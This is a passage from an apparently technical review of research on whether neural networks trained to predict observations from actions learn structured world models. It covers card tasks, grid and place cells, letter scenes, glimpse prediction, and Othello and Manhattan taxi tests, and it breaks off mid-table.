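$$w(s)+w(N)=w(s')+w(0)$$

$$w(s')-w(s)=w(N)-w(0)$$

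The right side of the second equation does not depend on the state, so a step north shifts the weights by the same amount, $d_N$, everywhere on the grid. A step east likewise shifts them by a fixed amount, $d_E$. The state $i$ steps east and $j$ steps north of the south-west corner therefore has weights $w(\text{corner})+i\,d_E+j\,d_N$. These points form a flat grid, and the order of the east and north steps does not affect the point reached.

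Withholding some of the 125 combinations from training would directly test which solution a network had learned, because only a network that had learned the grid could predict the result of a move left out of training.

The derivation relies on two things that prediction does not provide. The first is the addition of cards and actions, which comes from the architecture. A network that combined them differently could use a different shift for "north" in every state and still predict perfectly. Here, training contributes only the arrangement of the state weights.

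The more important assumption is that the two hidden activities are equal. The loss only requires the same prediction in both cases, and the second layer could turn two different patterns into the same cards. Recanatesi and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the activities became nearly identical in all their simulations and cite other studies that predict the same. The grid therefore depends on trained networks having an inductive bias towards merging states that require the same output.

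The equality can't hold exactly at the edge of the grid. If an agent at the northern edge stays in place when it tries to move north, the same argument gives $w(N)=w(0)$, which would make the northward shift zero everywhere. So at the edge, either the second layer merges different patterns or the learned grid bends. Recanatesi and colleagues claim only an approximate regularity.

### The map without the actions

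Recanatesi and colleagues also trained the network without the action as input. The network could then at best spread its prediction over several possible sets of cards, so they switched to a squared-error loss. The network's activity still formed a map of the states, but the map was distorted.

The order of the observations explains why a map appears at all. In the middle of the grid, any set of cards can be followed by five sets: the same one again and those of its four neighbours. Two adjacent states share two possible successors, as do two states that touch diagonally. States two steps apart in a straight line share one, and all other pairs share none. A network that gives similar activity to states with similar futures will therefore put nearby states close together.

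But these overlaps are the same for adjacent and diagonal states, although diagonal states are 1.4 times as far apart. They also don't require a step north to be the same shift everywhere. This probably contributes to the distortion.

Recanatesi and colleagues extend the derivation to recurrent networks. If two histories A and B lead to the same next observation through the same hidden state $r$, then

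$$W(r^A_{t-1}-r^B_{t-1})+W_o(o^A_t-o^B_t)+W_a(a^A_t-a^B_t)=0$$

where $W$, $W_o$ and $W_a$ are the weights for the previous hidden state, the observation and the action. If the action term is much larger than the observation term, differences between states have to match differences between actions, as in the card task. If the observation term dominates, the argument from shared successors applies. The starting assumption is riskier here than in the card task, though, because two different places can have the same next view and should not share a hidden state.

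### Prediction and copying in an arena

In the next experiment, the agent wandered around a square room with 64 × 64 locations and coloured walls. Five sensors, spread over 90 degrees in front of the agent, measured the distance and colour of the wall, giving 20 numbers per step. The action input specified one of eight compass directions or no movement, but not the exact direction the agent was facing. A recurrent network of 500 units learned to predict the 20 numbers for the next step.

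After training, individual units were active mainly in particular parts of the room. The three directions in which the network's activity varied most encoded the agent's position, and the next two encoded its heading. Together, these five accounted for 46% of the variation. The average colour of the visible walls was prominent early in training but not at the end.

Recanatesi and colleagues then trained the same network on the same inputs to reproduce the current observation instead of predicting the next one. Its units showed no spatial tuning. Comparing 50 smaller networks trained on each task gave a similar result, at least by linear measures. This control tests the role of prediction, not of action. A network that copies what it currently sees can ignore both its memory and the action.

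The control also doesn't show that only prediction produces spatial tuning. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier recurrent networks that developed place-tuned units when trained to reconstruct corrupted observations. A network has to use what it saw before to fill in the missing parts, which it doesn't need to do when copying a clean observation.

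Evidence for the effect of the actions themselves comes from the card network without action input and from similar tests on recurrent networks, in which position information was less regular without the actions. In both cases, action input made clearer a structure that was already partly present in the order of the observations.

### Symmetries and the need for interaction

In the card network, a move in the world corresponds to a fixed operation on the state. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of correspondence into a general definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. Their example is a grid with one object that can move horizontally or vertically and change colour in steps around a colour wheel. If the object leaves one side of the grid, it reappears on the opposite side. They call these changes symmetries because each alters some aspects of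 the world and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) gives the central condition in one line:

$$f(g\cdot x)=\rho(g)\,f(x)$$

Here $f$ turns an observation $x$ into a representation, $g$ is a change in the world, and $\rho(g)$ is the matching operation on the representation. Applying $g$ and then $f$ must give the same result as applying $f$ and then $\rho(g)$. The representation is disentangled if it also splits into parts so that, in the example, horizontal moves affect only one part, vertical moves only another, and colour changes only a third.

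Under the definition, no representation can have independent parts for rotations about the three axes, because turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. But the definition assumes that someone has already chosen how to divide the symmetries, and some divisions mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover the natural division by acting on the world, but leave this to future work.

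*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that an unordered collection of still images cannot determine how the symmetries act. Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and one action changes its colour. In one world the action takes red to green, green to blue and blue to red. In another it cycles through the colours in the reverse order. Both worlds produce the same images, so a learner must see what the action does to tell them apart.

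The theorem compares still images with recorded actions and their results, so it does not cover video without actions. If the three-colour object steps forwards or backwards at random, video doesn't help, because green and blue follow red equally often. With six colours, however, video shows which colours are neighbours on the wheel. That is enough to recover the whole circle, and only the direction in which each action moves remains unknown. As in the card task, the order of the observations provides much of the layout, and the actions show what each move does.

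Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also trained networks on images of a disc that moves in four directions on a plane whose opposite edges connect. Fixed shifts do not work in this world. If $N$ steps east bring the disc back to where it started, then $N d_E=0$, so $d_E$ has to be zero. Rotations do work, because they can return to their starting point. The desired representation turns each coordinate into an angle and stores two numbers for it:

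$$(x,y)\mapsto\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{N},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi y}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi y}{N}\right)$$

A horizontal move rotates the first pair of numbers in the learned state, and a vertical move rotates the second. The network learned a matrix for each action from 15,000 transitions, while also learning to reconstruct the images. The learned matrices were very close to ideal rotations of about 60 degrees per step.

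Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built in the separation of the two coordinates, though, by fixing some entries of each matrix so that horizontal moves could change only the first pair of numbers and vertical moves only the second. When they let the network learn all the entries, the matrices still described the effect of every action, but the representation mixed the two coordinates. Some theorems on learned representations also allow this mixing.

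The approach also depends on simple, reversible actions that correspond to the symmetries. Moving the eyes around a kitchen comes fairly close to this ideal, but eating an item or pouring out a kettle does not, because the agent cannot undo it. Even adding a second object breaks the symmetry whenever the two objects come close, since the same movement no longer always has the same effect.

### Spatial maps with and without movement signals

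Much of the later work aims to explain two kinds of brain cell. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when an animal is at a particular place. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fires at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor.

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units to predict the next sensory observation from a noisy, partly masked observation and the agent's own speed and rotation. By their criteria, 58 units resembled grid cells and 307 resembled place cells. Both kinds of unit still appeared when they repeated the training with no movement input, which they attribute to successive observations already carrying the information about movement. Nearby places in their simulated arena produce similar observations, so some of the geometry was available in the sensory input itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about worlds where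 neighbouring places look nothing alike, such as the card task, in which neighbouring states have unrelated cards.

Gomez, Bowling and colleagues (2025) also obtained a wide range of cell types from sequences of images, including units resembling place cells, grid cells and cells that respond to boundaries. In *Representations in the hippocampal-entorhinal system emerge from learning sensory predictions*, they trained a model to give similar representations to images that follow each other in time. This objective is looser than predicting the next image, but both learn from the order of the observations.

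Movement also determines what the network gets to see. In *From Movement to Cognitive Maps*, Abrate, Muessig and colleagues (2026) simulated the movements of rats at four stages, from crawling pups to adults. Their network received a low-resolution view and the simulated rat's velocity and rotation, and predicted the next view. As they trained it on each stage in turn, its spatial tuning increased. The same amount of training on crawling alone produced hardly any spatial representation.

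A possible explanation is that older rats move faster, so there is more change to predict between views. To test this, Abrate and colleagues lengthened the time between views in the crawling data until successive views differed as much as in the adult data. Networks trained on the adjusted data still encoded position less accurately than those trained on adult data, which suggests that the pattern of movement matters as well as the amount of visual change. Even with adult movements, the share of units that behaved like place cells reached the level seen in real rats only when Abrate and colleagues added input from simulated grid cells.

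### The dispute over design choices

The best-known artificial grid cells came from networks that learned to report their position, not to predict observations. They received the agent's velocity and had to output either its coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells. In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that the brain-like patterns depended on particular design choices. The dispute went through a reply by Sorscher and colleagues and two further rebuttals, according to Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*

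One disagreement was over how finely researchers had to tune the networks to get grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington do not consider the need for fine tuning fatal, since the brain could use the parameters that work. They see the choice of targets as a more serious problem. The targets were simulated place cells, each with a difference-of-Gaussians response (a narrow peak minus a broader one), but a plain Gaussian peak fits real place cells better. The difference of Gaussians emphasises spatial patterns of one particular size, and requiring units to have non-negative activity then favours a triangular lattice of that size. Many more realistic targets produced no grid cells, so the researchers had largely put the pattern in through their choice of targets.

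Dorrell and Whittington still argue that grid cells are linked to movement. Networks that only encode position in this way produce lattices in two orientations, 30 degrees apart, a pattern not found in brains. The lattices line up when the networks must also do path integration, which means working out the current position by adding up past movements.

The reason is similar to the derivation for the card task. Grid cells that share a lattice have patterns that are shifted copies of one another. So wherever the animal is, a step north passes activity from a given cell to the cell whose pattern lies one step further north.

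Wang and colleagues answer the objection about targets, because their network predicts observations and receives no place-cell targets. But their grid-like units depend on other modeling choices. They require each unit either to excite or to inhibit all the units it connects to, as most neurons do. Without that rule, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When they let each unit learn a constant offset, which their standard model fixes at zero, no grid-like units remained, though place-like units still appeared. Across ten random starting points, the network developed an average of 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19) and 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5).

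The criticism is therefore largely right about grid cells, but it is weaker against the broader claim that prediction produces geometry. In the card task, the layer's combined activity represents the grid, so no single unit has to fire in a lattice pattern.

Spatial tuning in single units can also be misleading. *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers find a place cell's preferred location by plotting its activity on a floor plan that the animal does not have. In the paper's model, units that respond to a particular sequence of observations look like place cells when plotted this way.

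Levenstein, Efremov and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*, tested whether networks could use their maps to simulate movement through the environment without sensory input. Every form of predictive training they tried produced units tuned to places. Simulation worked only in networks that had recurrent connections, received head direction and were trained to predict several steps of observations. One-step prediction was therefore enough for spatial tuning in these networks, but not for simulating movement without sensory input. However, the letter-scene network of Ventura and colleagues did learn path integration from one-step prediction.

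## Tracking position and binding items to places

Recanatesi and colleagues used a single layout throughout the card task, so their network could store it permanently in its weights. But an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen has to learn where the kettle is within a few glances, without changing its weights. Ventura and colleagues created this situation with scenes of scattered letters, so their experiment is probably the most direct test of the hypothesis so far.

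### The letter scenes

Each scene has four to six letters at random positions in a square from −4 to 4 in both directions. Letters can repeat, but no two are closer than 0.25. A sequence starts at a letter in the centre, and at every step the gaze jumps to another letter chosen at random. The network receives the current letter and the displacement to the next one, given as two numbers, and has to predict the next letter.

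The network has three layers of 512 gated recurrent units each, which learn how much of their old state to keep at each step. Ventura and colleagues trained it on about eight million newly generated scenes, with one 100-step sequence per scene. They then froze the weights and tested the network on scenes not used in training.

Without the displacement, even a predictor that knew the scene would be right only one time in five, because in a scene with six different letters, the next letter is equally likely to be any of the other five. The displacement alone is not enough, because the same displacement leads to different letters from different starting points. The predictor also can't work out what is in a new scene from earlier ones, because any letter can be anywhere.

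The network's accuracy on 500 new scenes rose as the sequence went on and peaked within 35 steps. Its weights were frozen, so it could only have stored the scene in its hidden state, a process researchers call in-context learning.

### An algorithm for the task

Ventura and colleagues proposed a simple algorithm that the network might have learned. The algorithm keeps a current position, which starts at (0, 0), and a dictionary of the letter found at each position. At every step, it stores the current letter under the current position, adds the displacement to the position, and looks up the new position in the dictionary. If there is an entry, it predicts that letter. Otherwise, it guesses at random.

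Suppose a scene has the letter c at the centre, m at (2, 1) and t at (−1, 2).

| Step | Current letter | Dictionary after storing it | Displacement | New position | Prediction | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | (0, 0): c | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | random guess | m |
| 2 | m | (0, 0): c; (2, 1): m | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | c | c |
| 3 | c | unchanged | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | random guess | t |
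| 4 | t | (0, 0): c; (2, 1): m; (−1, 2): t | (3, −1) | (2, 1) | m | m |

The last prediction is correct even though the gaze has never moved directly between t and m. The algorithm needs both path integration, which gives the position (2, 1), and binding, which connects that position to the letter m.

A network that memorised only past transitions, such as "from c, the displacement (2, 1) leads to m", would have to guess at step 4, because none of the three transitions it had stored starts at t. A scene of six letters has 30 possible jumps, so this network would need 30 entries to store them all, whereas the dictionary needs six. But a long sequence would include most of these jumps, so high accuracy on ordinary sequences doesn't show which solution a network has learned.

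Ventura and colleagues withheld some displacements for the first 100 steps of a sequence, then tested the network on them. It predicted the right letter 99.2% of the time, so it must have worked out the answer by combining displacements it had seen. The definition of a structured world model requires this kind of recombination.

The result doesn't prove that the network uses fixed positions like the algorithm does, because a network could also get the withheld displacements right by storing each letter's position relative to the current gaze and shifting all these positions at every jump. Both solutions add up movements and bind letters to places, and they differ only in the origin of the map.

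### Position and binding in the hidden state

To probe the network, Ventura and colleagues arranged six letters at the centre and corners of a pentagon and trained classifiers to read letters and positions from the network's activity between steps 35 and 100. In the first layer, the classifiers identified both the current and next positions perfectly, although the network had received only relative movements. Accuracy on positions fell slightly in the deeper layers. The next letter instead became easier to read from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network first computes the position and then retrieves the letter.

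A control tested the classifiers on the position two steps ahead, which depends on a jump the network has not yet received as input. They scored 20%, which is chance when the gaze can go to any of five places.

The withheld displacements make it unlikely that the classifier added up the movements, since the network had to combine them itself to predict the right letter. But the probes cannot show whether the map's origin is the first letter or the current gaze position. A network that stores everything relative to the gaze would have a vector pointing back to the first letter, which is the current position with its sign reversed.

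The hidden state could contain a letter and a position without linking them. Ventura and colleagues therefore trained another classifier to identify the letter and position together, as one of 156 combinations. If a classifier gets the letter right 90% of the time and the position 80% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it should get both right 72% of the time. Joint accuracy above this product suggests that the network represents the pair as a unit.

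Joint accuracy exceeded the product in the first two layers for the next letter and its position, and in one layer for the current letter and its position. In the remaining cases, the classifiers decoded both parts perfectly, so joint accuracy could not exceed the product.

However, joint accuracy could exceed the product without any binding if the hidden state were sometimes noisy, because letter and position would then tend to be unreadable on the same occasions. Ventura and colleagues checked this by pairing the current position with the next letter, and the current letter with the next position. Noise should also raise joint accuracy above the product for these mismatched pairs, but their accuracy was barely above the product or even below it. The results held up in networks with two other random starting points, and in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design,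 of the same size.

Ventura and colleagues also tested whether a network could bind letters to positions where it had never seen them. They trained it on scenes in which the letter k appeared only at position (1, 1), and no other letter appeared there or within 0.25 of it. At test, k appeared only in the other three quadrants, and a different letter appeared at (1, 1). The network learned to predict both. It could therefore bind a familiar letter to a familiar position even when the two had never appeared together in training, rather than being limited to a fixed list of permitted pairs.

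### A memory that is slow to change

The network updates a changed letter more slowly than the algorithm, whose dictionary replaces the old entry on the next visit. When Ventura and colleagues changed one of six letters at step 35, the network still predicted the other five as well as before, but it learned the new letter only gradually. For about 30 steps, most of its mistakes at the changed position were predictions of the old letter. This error became much rarer after 180 steps.

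Adding a letter at an empty position was also slow. The network reached its best accuracy on the new letter after about 50 steps, or roughly eight visits, whereas a dictionary would need only one visit. It took about as long when the letter appeared at step 100 as when it appeared at step 35, so the memory had not become more rigid. The later test ran well past the length of the 100-step training sequences, and the network evidently still tracked its position.

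One possible explanation for the intrusions is that the network stores all its bindings on top of each other. Suppose that each letter has a vector $x_i$ and each position a vector $p_i$, and that the memory is the sum of their products:

$$M=\sum_i x_i p_i^{\top}$$

If the position vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying $M$ by $p_j$ returns $x_j$, the letter at that position. But if every visit adds another copy of the product, the multiplication returns $6x_{\text{old}}+x_{\text{new}}$ after six visits to the old letter and one to the new letter. The old letter has more weight until the new one has had as many visits. Ventura and colleagues suggest checking whether the network's memory has this form, which psychologists have long proposed as a way for neural networks to represent structure.

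This would not explain why the network was slow to learn a letter at an empty position. The training data may be part of the reason. Training scenes never changed, so the network gained nothing by overwriting a letter quickly. It also rarely saw a letter for the first time late in a scene. In a scene of six letters, the chance that a given letter remains unseen until after step 35 is about one in 2,000. Training on scenes that change would show whether the slowness comes from the network's design or its training data.

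### Limits of the letter scenes

The inputs make the network's task much easier. The letters are ready-made, so the network doesn't need object slots. It also receives exact displacements, and every jump lands on a letter, so it never has to represent empty space, correct for drift or determine whether two slightly different positions are the same. Apart from the interventions, nothing moves or changes.

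Ventura and colleagues also use "binding" in a narrow sense. In cognitive science, the word often refers to joining features into an object, such as the colour red and the shape of a cup. The letter network only has to link an item to a place so that it can retrieve the item from the place. Its task never requires it to retrieve a position from a letter, and Ventura and colleagues did not test whether it could. Of the properties in the first section, the experiment gives good evidence for path integration and for one half of binding.

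### Predicting glimpses of natural scenes

The letter scenes are a simplified version of an experiment with photographs. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained Glimpse Prediction Networks. A separate model of human eye movements chose seven points in each photograph, starting at the centre. At each point the network received a small square of the image (the glimpse) and had to predict the next one.

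Thorat and colleagues used four networks to separate the effects of memory and action input. Two were recurrent and two had no memory. In each pair, one network received the displacement of the next eye movement and the other did not.

All four learned which things occur together. On photographs not seen in training, their predictions were closer to glimpses from the same scene than to glimpses from other scenes, by more than 0.41 in cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles). A network can learn such associations, for example that beaches go with sky, without knowing where it will look next.

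The networks learned the spatial arrangement of scenes only when they received eye movements as input. Thorat and colleagues compared each prediction with the true next glimpse and with other glimpses of the same scene, correcting for how similar the images already were. With eye-movement input, the predictions were more similar to the true glimpse than to the others by 0.11 on average. Without it, the difference was 0.0005, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the recurrent network with eye-movement input received a glimpse of a beach and an upward eye movement, its prediction most resembled a glimpse of sky.

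Such predictions could come from general knowledge about photographs, in which the sky is usually at the top. To test for memory of the particular scene, Thorat and colleagues took glimpses from different photographs and assigned them at random to the first four points of a sequence. They then simulated an eye movement back to one of those points. The random assignment made knowledge of typical layouts useless, but the full network, with recurrence and eye movements, still retrieved the glimpse it had seen at that point.

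The recurrent network with eye-movement input succeeded even when the numbers describing each glimpse were shuffled, so that the content resembled nothing in the training images. This test goes further than the one with the letter k, in which both the letter and the position were familiar. The network with eye-movement input but no recurrence succeeded only on the natural scenes. The recurrent network without eye-movement input failed in all conditions because it received no information about which point it was about to revisit.

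The full network also tracked the position of its gaze. A linear probe on its first recurrent layer recovered the absolute location almost perfectly throughout the sequence. The same probe failed on the untrained network and on networks that lacked either ingredient. The main results from the letter scenes therefore extend to much richer content, though only over short sequences.

### A worse match to the brain

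Thorat and colleagues also compared the networks with human visual cortex, using brain scans of eight people who had each viewed the same 515 photographs. For every pair of photographs, they measured how much the brain's responses differed and how much the network's activity differed. The table gives the share of variance in the brain's differences that each network explained in the ventral visual cortex, a region that responds to objects and scenes. The columns are for the three pretrained vision networks that supplied the glimpse descriptions. The first and third had learned from images without labels, and the second had learned to classify images.

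| Network | SimCLR | Image classifier | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrence, no eye movements | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Eye movements only | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Recurrence only | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Recurrence and eye movements | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Adding eye movements to the simplest network improved its predictions but made it less like the brain. The same happened with ten of the eleven vision networks that Thorat and colleagues tried, and the other showed no reliable difference. In recurrent networks, adding eye movements reduced similarity to the brain in seven cases, increased it in three and made no difference in one.

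Thorat and colleagues offer several explanations. A network that isn't given the location of the next fixation has to learn what else is likely to be in the scene, regardless of where. What it learns may better match what the ventral cortex represents when people keep their eyes on the centre of a picture, as they did in the scanner. The brain might also encode locations differently from the network.

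This result is little evidence against the hypothesis, which is about whether prediction produces structure, not whether that structure resembles the brain's. But it gives a reason not to treat similarity to the brain as evidence of a structured world model, since the recurrent network without eye movements matched the brain best even though it could not remember what was where.

### What the glimpse networks were given

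The glimpse networks relied on a vision network that was already trained, and its weights stayed frozen. When Thorat and colleagues trained it along with the predictor, they got no meaningful results, either in the network's behaviour or in its match to the brain. They suspect that their roughly 115,000 photographs were not varied enough, since the vision networks had originally learned from a million images or more. They may be right, but the experiment shows only how prediction can organise existing visual features, not how it could produce them.

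The loss also differed from the plain objective because it was contrastive. Training pulled the prediction towards the true next glimpse and pushed it away from other glimpses, some of which came from the same photograph. A network that predicted only the general type of scene would therefore do badly, so training directly rewarded the network for telling places within a scene apart. The comparison shows that the loss could not create spatial knowledge without eye-movement input, but it may have made that knowledge easier to learn.

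### Building the separation in

The idea that an agent should store places and contents separately is older than either experiment. In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) built this idea into a network that also learns by predicting the next observation from past observations and actions. The network moves around maps whose places have randomly assigned contents. Maps of one type share the same geometry but have different contents.

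One group of units, $g$, represents the place. Each action has its own set of weights, which turn the $g$ of one place into the $g$ of the next. Another group, $x$, represents what the network observes. A third group, $p$, combines the two, and each of its units is active only when its place input and its observation input are both active. The network stores these combinations by strengthening the connections between units that are active together (Hebbian learning). To predict, it updates $g$ using the action, then uses the new $g$ to retrieve the matching combination from memory. It can also use a familiar observation to correct errors in $g$. The letter scenes don't need this correction because their displacements are exact.

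The Hebbian connections change at every step and store the contents of the current map. The other weights are learned slowly during training, rather than designed, and store what all the maps have in common. They have to give each place a different $g$, and that $g$ has to be the same no matter how the agent got there. On a family tree, for instance, the action "uncle" has to change $g$ in the same way as "father" followed by "brother".

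After training, the network could predict what it would find when it returned to a place from a new direction. Its accuracy on a new map depended on how many places it had visited, not on how many of the connections between them it had used. Whittington and colleagues give the example of a small hexagonal map, where an agent that knows the geometry can infer all 42 connections after visiting every place in 18 steps. The network made similar inferences about family trees. After learning that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it could name Fran as Bob's niece.

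Many of the $g$ units developed grid-like patterns that stayed the same across maps, whereas the $p$ units resembled place cells and changed their preferred locations between maps. The design separates the two groups, so their separation is not evidence that prediction alone would produce it. The letter network has no special place units or separate memory, yet it also predicted displacements it had not seen in the current scene. This suggests that such a design is helpful but not necessary, at least for scenes of up to six letters. Whittington and colleagues used square maps of 64 to 121 places, and nobody has shown that the letter network would scale to that size.

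### How much the architecture matters

*MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) provides a comparison on larger maps. The networks moved around a grid 64 squares wide, where half the squares were empty and the rest each held one of 16 objects. They trained on sequences that alternated between moves and observations, without labels to distinguish the two. Rambaud and colleagues measured accuracy only when a network returned to a square it had already visited, since no network could predict the content of a new one.

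A standard transformer with four layers reached 82%, but dropped to 68% on longer sequences in a larger and emptier grid. The new models, which have path integration built in, needed only one layer and scored between 99% and 100% in both settings. A standard transformer encodes how many tokens apart two observations are, which helps little in working out how far apart they are on the map. The new models instead keep a running sum of learned movements and use it to compare places.

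Rambaud and colleagues built in the addition, but the models still had to learn what to add. After training, the models treated observations as almost no movement and opposite moves as movements in opposite directions. The standard transformers were small, and larger ones might do better. But the result shows that the same training data and next-token objective can lead to very different maps.

Adding the latest displacement to a running total is a natural solution for a recurrent network, whereas a transformer has to work out each position from the whole list of past moves. The letter network had no dictionary or position units, but its recurrent architecture may still have made path integration easier to learn. Ventura and colleagues compared the network only with another recurrent design.

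*Self-motion as a structural prior* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, noisy or ambiguous images. Its predictor learned to align its internal state with the output of a module designed for path integration. In a simulated environment where many places looked alike, this reduced next-image prediction error by 41.8% and position error by 14.1%, compared with the predictor alone. Simpler velocity signals also improved image prediction in all three environments tested, but improved position estimates in only some of them.

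### Energy efficiency as an alternative

A network may also learn to track its position without an explicit prediction loss. In *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025) trained a recurrent network on sequences of image patches and eye movements. The loss was the average size of the total input to each unit, a rough measure of the energy a brain would use. The image always fully excited the first layer, so the network could save energy only by cancelling that excitation with inhibitory feedback.

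A linear probe recovered the gaze position in the image from the two hidden layers, with $R^2$ values of 0.91 and 0.93 for the two coordinates, where 1 would be perfect. Nortmann and colleagues then switched off the 22 hidden units, out of 4,096, that contributed most to the probe. The feedback now matched the current patch instead of the one about to appear. Energy use rose to about the level of a network trained without eye-movement input, whereas switching off 22 random units had no notable effect. This is stronger evidence than the probes on the letter network, because it shows that the network used the units from which the probe read the position.

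Nortmann and colleagues credit energy efficiency with producing the position code. But their loss contains a prediction task. Let $v_i$ be the brightness of pixel $i$ in the new patch, and $f_i$ the feedback that the network sends to that pixel's unit as the patch arrives. The unit's contribution to the loss is then

$$|v_i+f_i|$$

which is zero if $f_i=-v_i$. The network therefore has to predict the new pixel and send the negative of its prediction. Each patch stays for six time steps, and after the first the network can simply cancel what it already sees. When the eyes move, however, it has to use the eye movement to anticipate the next patch. The pixel units make up four-fifths of all units, so this is a large part of the loss.

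The experiment is thus closer to action-conditioned prediction than its title suggests. The added penalty on hidden-layer activity may explain why so few units carry the position. Nortmann and colleagues compared their loss with objectives for recognising objects and for keeping the network's activity stable over time, and neither produced a comparable position code. They did not compare it with a plain next-patch prediction loss, so it is unclear whether the position code needs the penalty.

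## Whether equivalent histories lead to the same internal state

The letter network could predict the result of gaze jumps it had never made in a scene, so its record of where a letter was did not depend on how the gaze had reached that letter. More generally, two histories should lead to the same internal state in a structured world model if and only if they leave the same future.

The prediction loss does not force a network to map equivalent histories to the same internal state. A network can keep two states for one situation without raising its loss, as long as it predicts correctly from both. If it merges them, the cause is an inductive bias, such as a memory too small to hold duplicates. The loss does penalize the opposite error, because a network that confuses two different situations will eventually make a wrong prediction in one of them.

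Most research on this question uses sequences that contain only actions. The network predicts the next Othello move or taxi turn with no observations of the board or the street in its input, so the results are only indirect evidence about action-conditioned prediction.

### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4 or that discs change colour.

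One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 110,000 championship games. The first network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a network on the random games after removing all those that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

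A small nonlinear probe could read the board from the first network's activity with errors on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The predicted moves then changed to match the altered board.

Earlier linear probes had misclassified at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black discs switch between these two categories at every turn, so no fixed direction in the network's activity can stand for "black". A linear probe trained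 with the new labels was up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single vector to the activity was enough to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board. After this edit, the set of predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.7 without the edit.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves and found that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features.

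Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps through shortcuts that don't need every square. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that describes the network's computations as a bag of heuristics. Evidence from that analysis suggests that the network uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. Many local rules can still add up to the right board, so this evidence does not by itself show that equivalent games lead to different internal states.

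The probes also leave open whether two games that reach the same board produce the same internal state. They show that the network represents different boards differently, but a probe could decode the same 64 squares from quite different activations. Those differences might still affect later predictions.

### Looking further than the next move

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a model can produce legal moves almost all the time while storing nothing about the board. In their simplified version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven produces a legal next move in more than 99% of positions.

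Two positions in this game may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a sequence of moves is legal in one and illegal in the other. Vafa and colleagues based their tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from formal language theory, which guarantees that such a sequence exists whenever two states are really different.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. It generates 30 continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model gives every move in them a probability above 0.01 after the other. If even one continuation falls short, the pair fails.

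The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the history where they are legal. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions between the two histories that match real differences in which continuations are legal.

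The tests gave opposite results on the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When a tenth of each network's moves were replaced with other legal moves, the championship network completed only about 5% of games without an illegal move, while the random-game network completed 97%.

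So a network trained to predict action-only sequences can merge equivalent histories almost perfectly, at least by this behavioural measure. The difference between the networks probably comes from their data, but the random games were both more varied and nearly 200 times as numerous, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### Manhattan from turn-by-turn directions

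Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, then directions such as "north" or "east", then a symbol that marks the end of the ride. After the origin and destination, that symbol is the only evidence in the data of the taxi's location.

The researchers trained transformers on shortest routes between real pickup and drop-off points, on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and on random walks. The last column of the table shows how often a transformer still completed a valid route when a tenth of its turns were replaced with random legal ones.

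| Training data | Legal next turns | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours |
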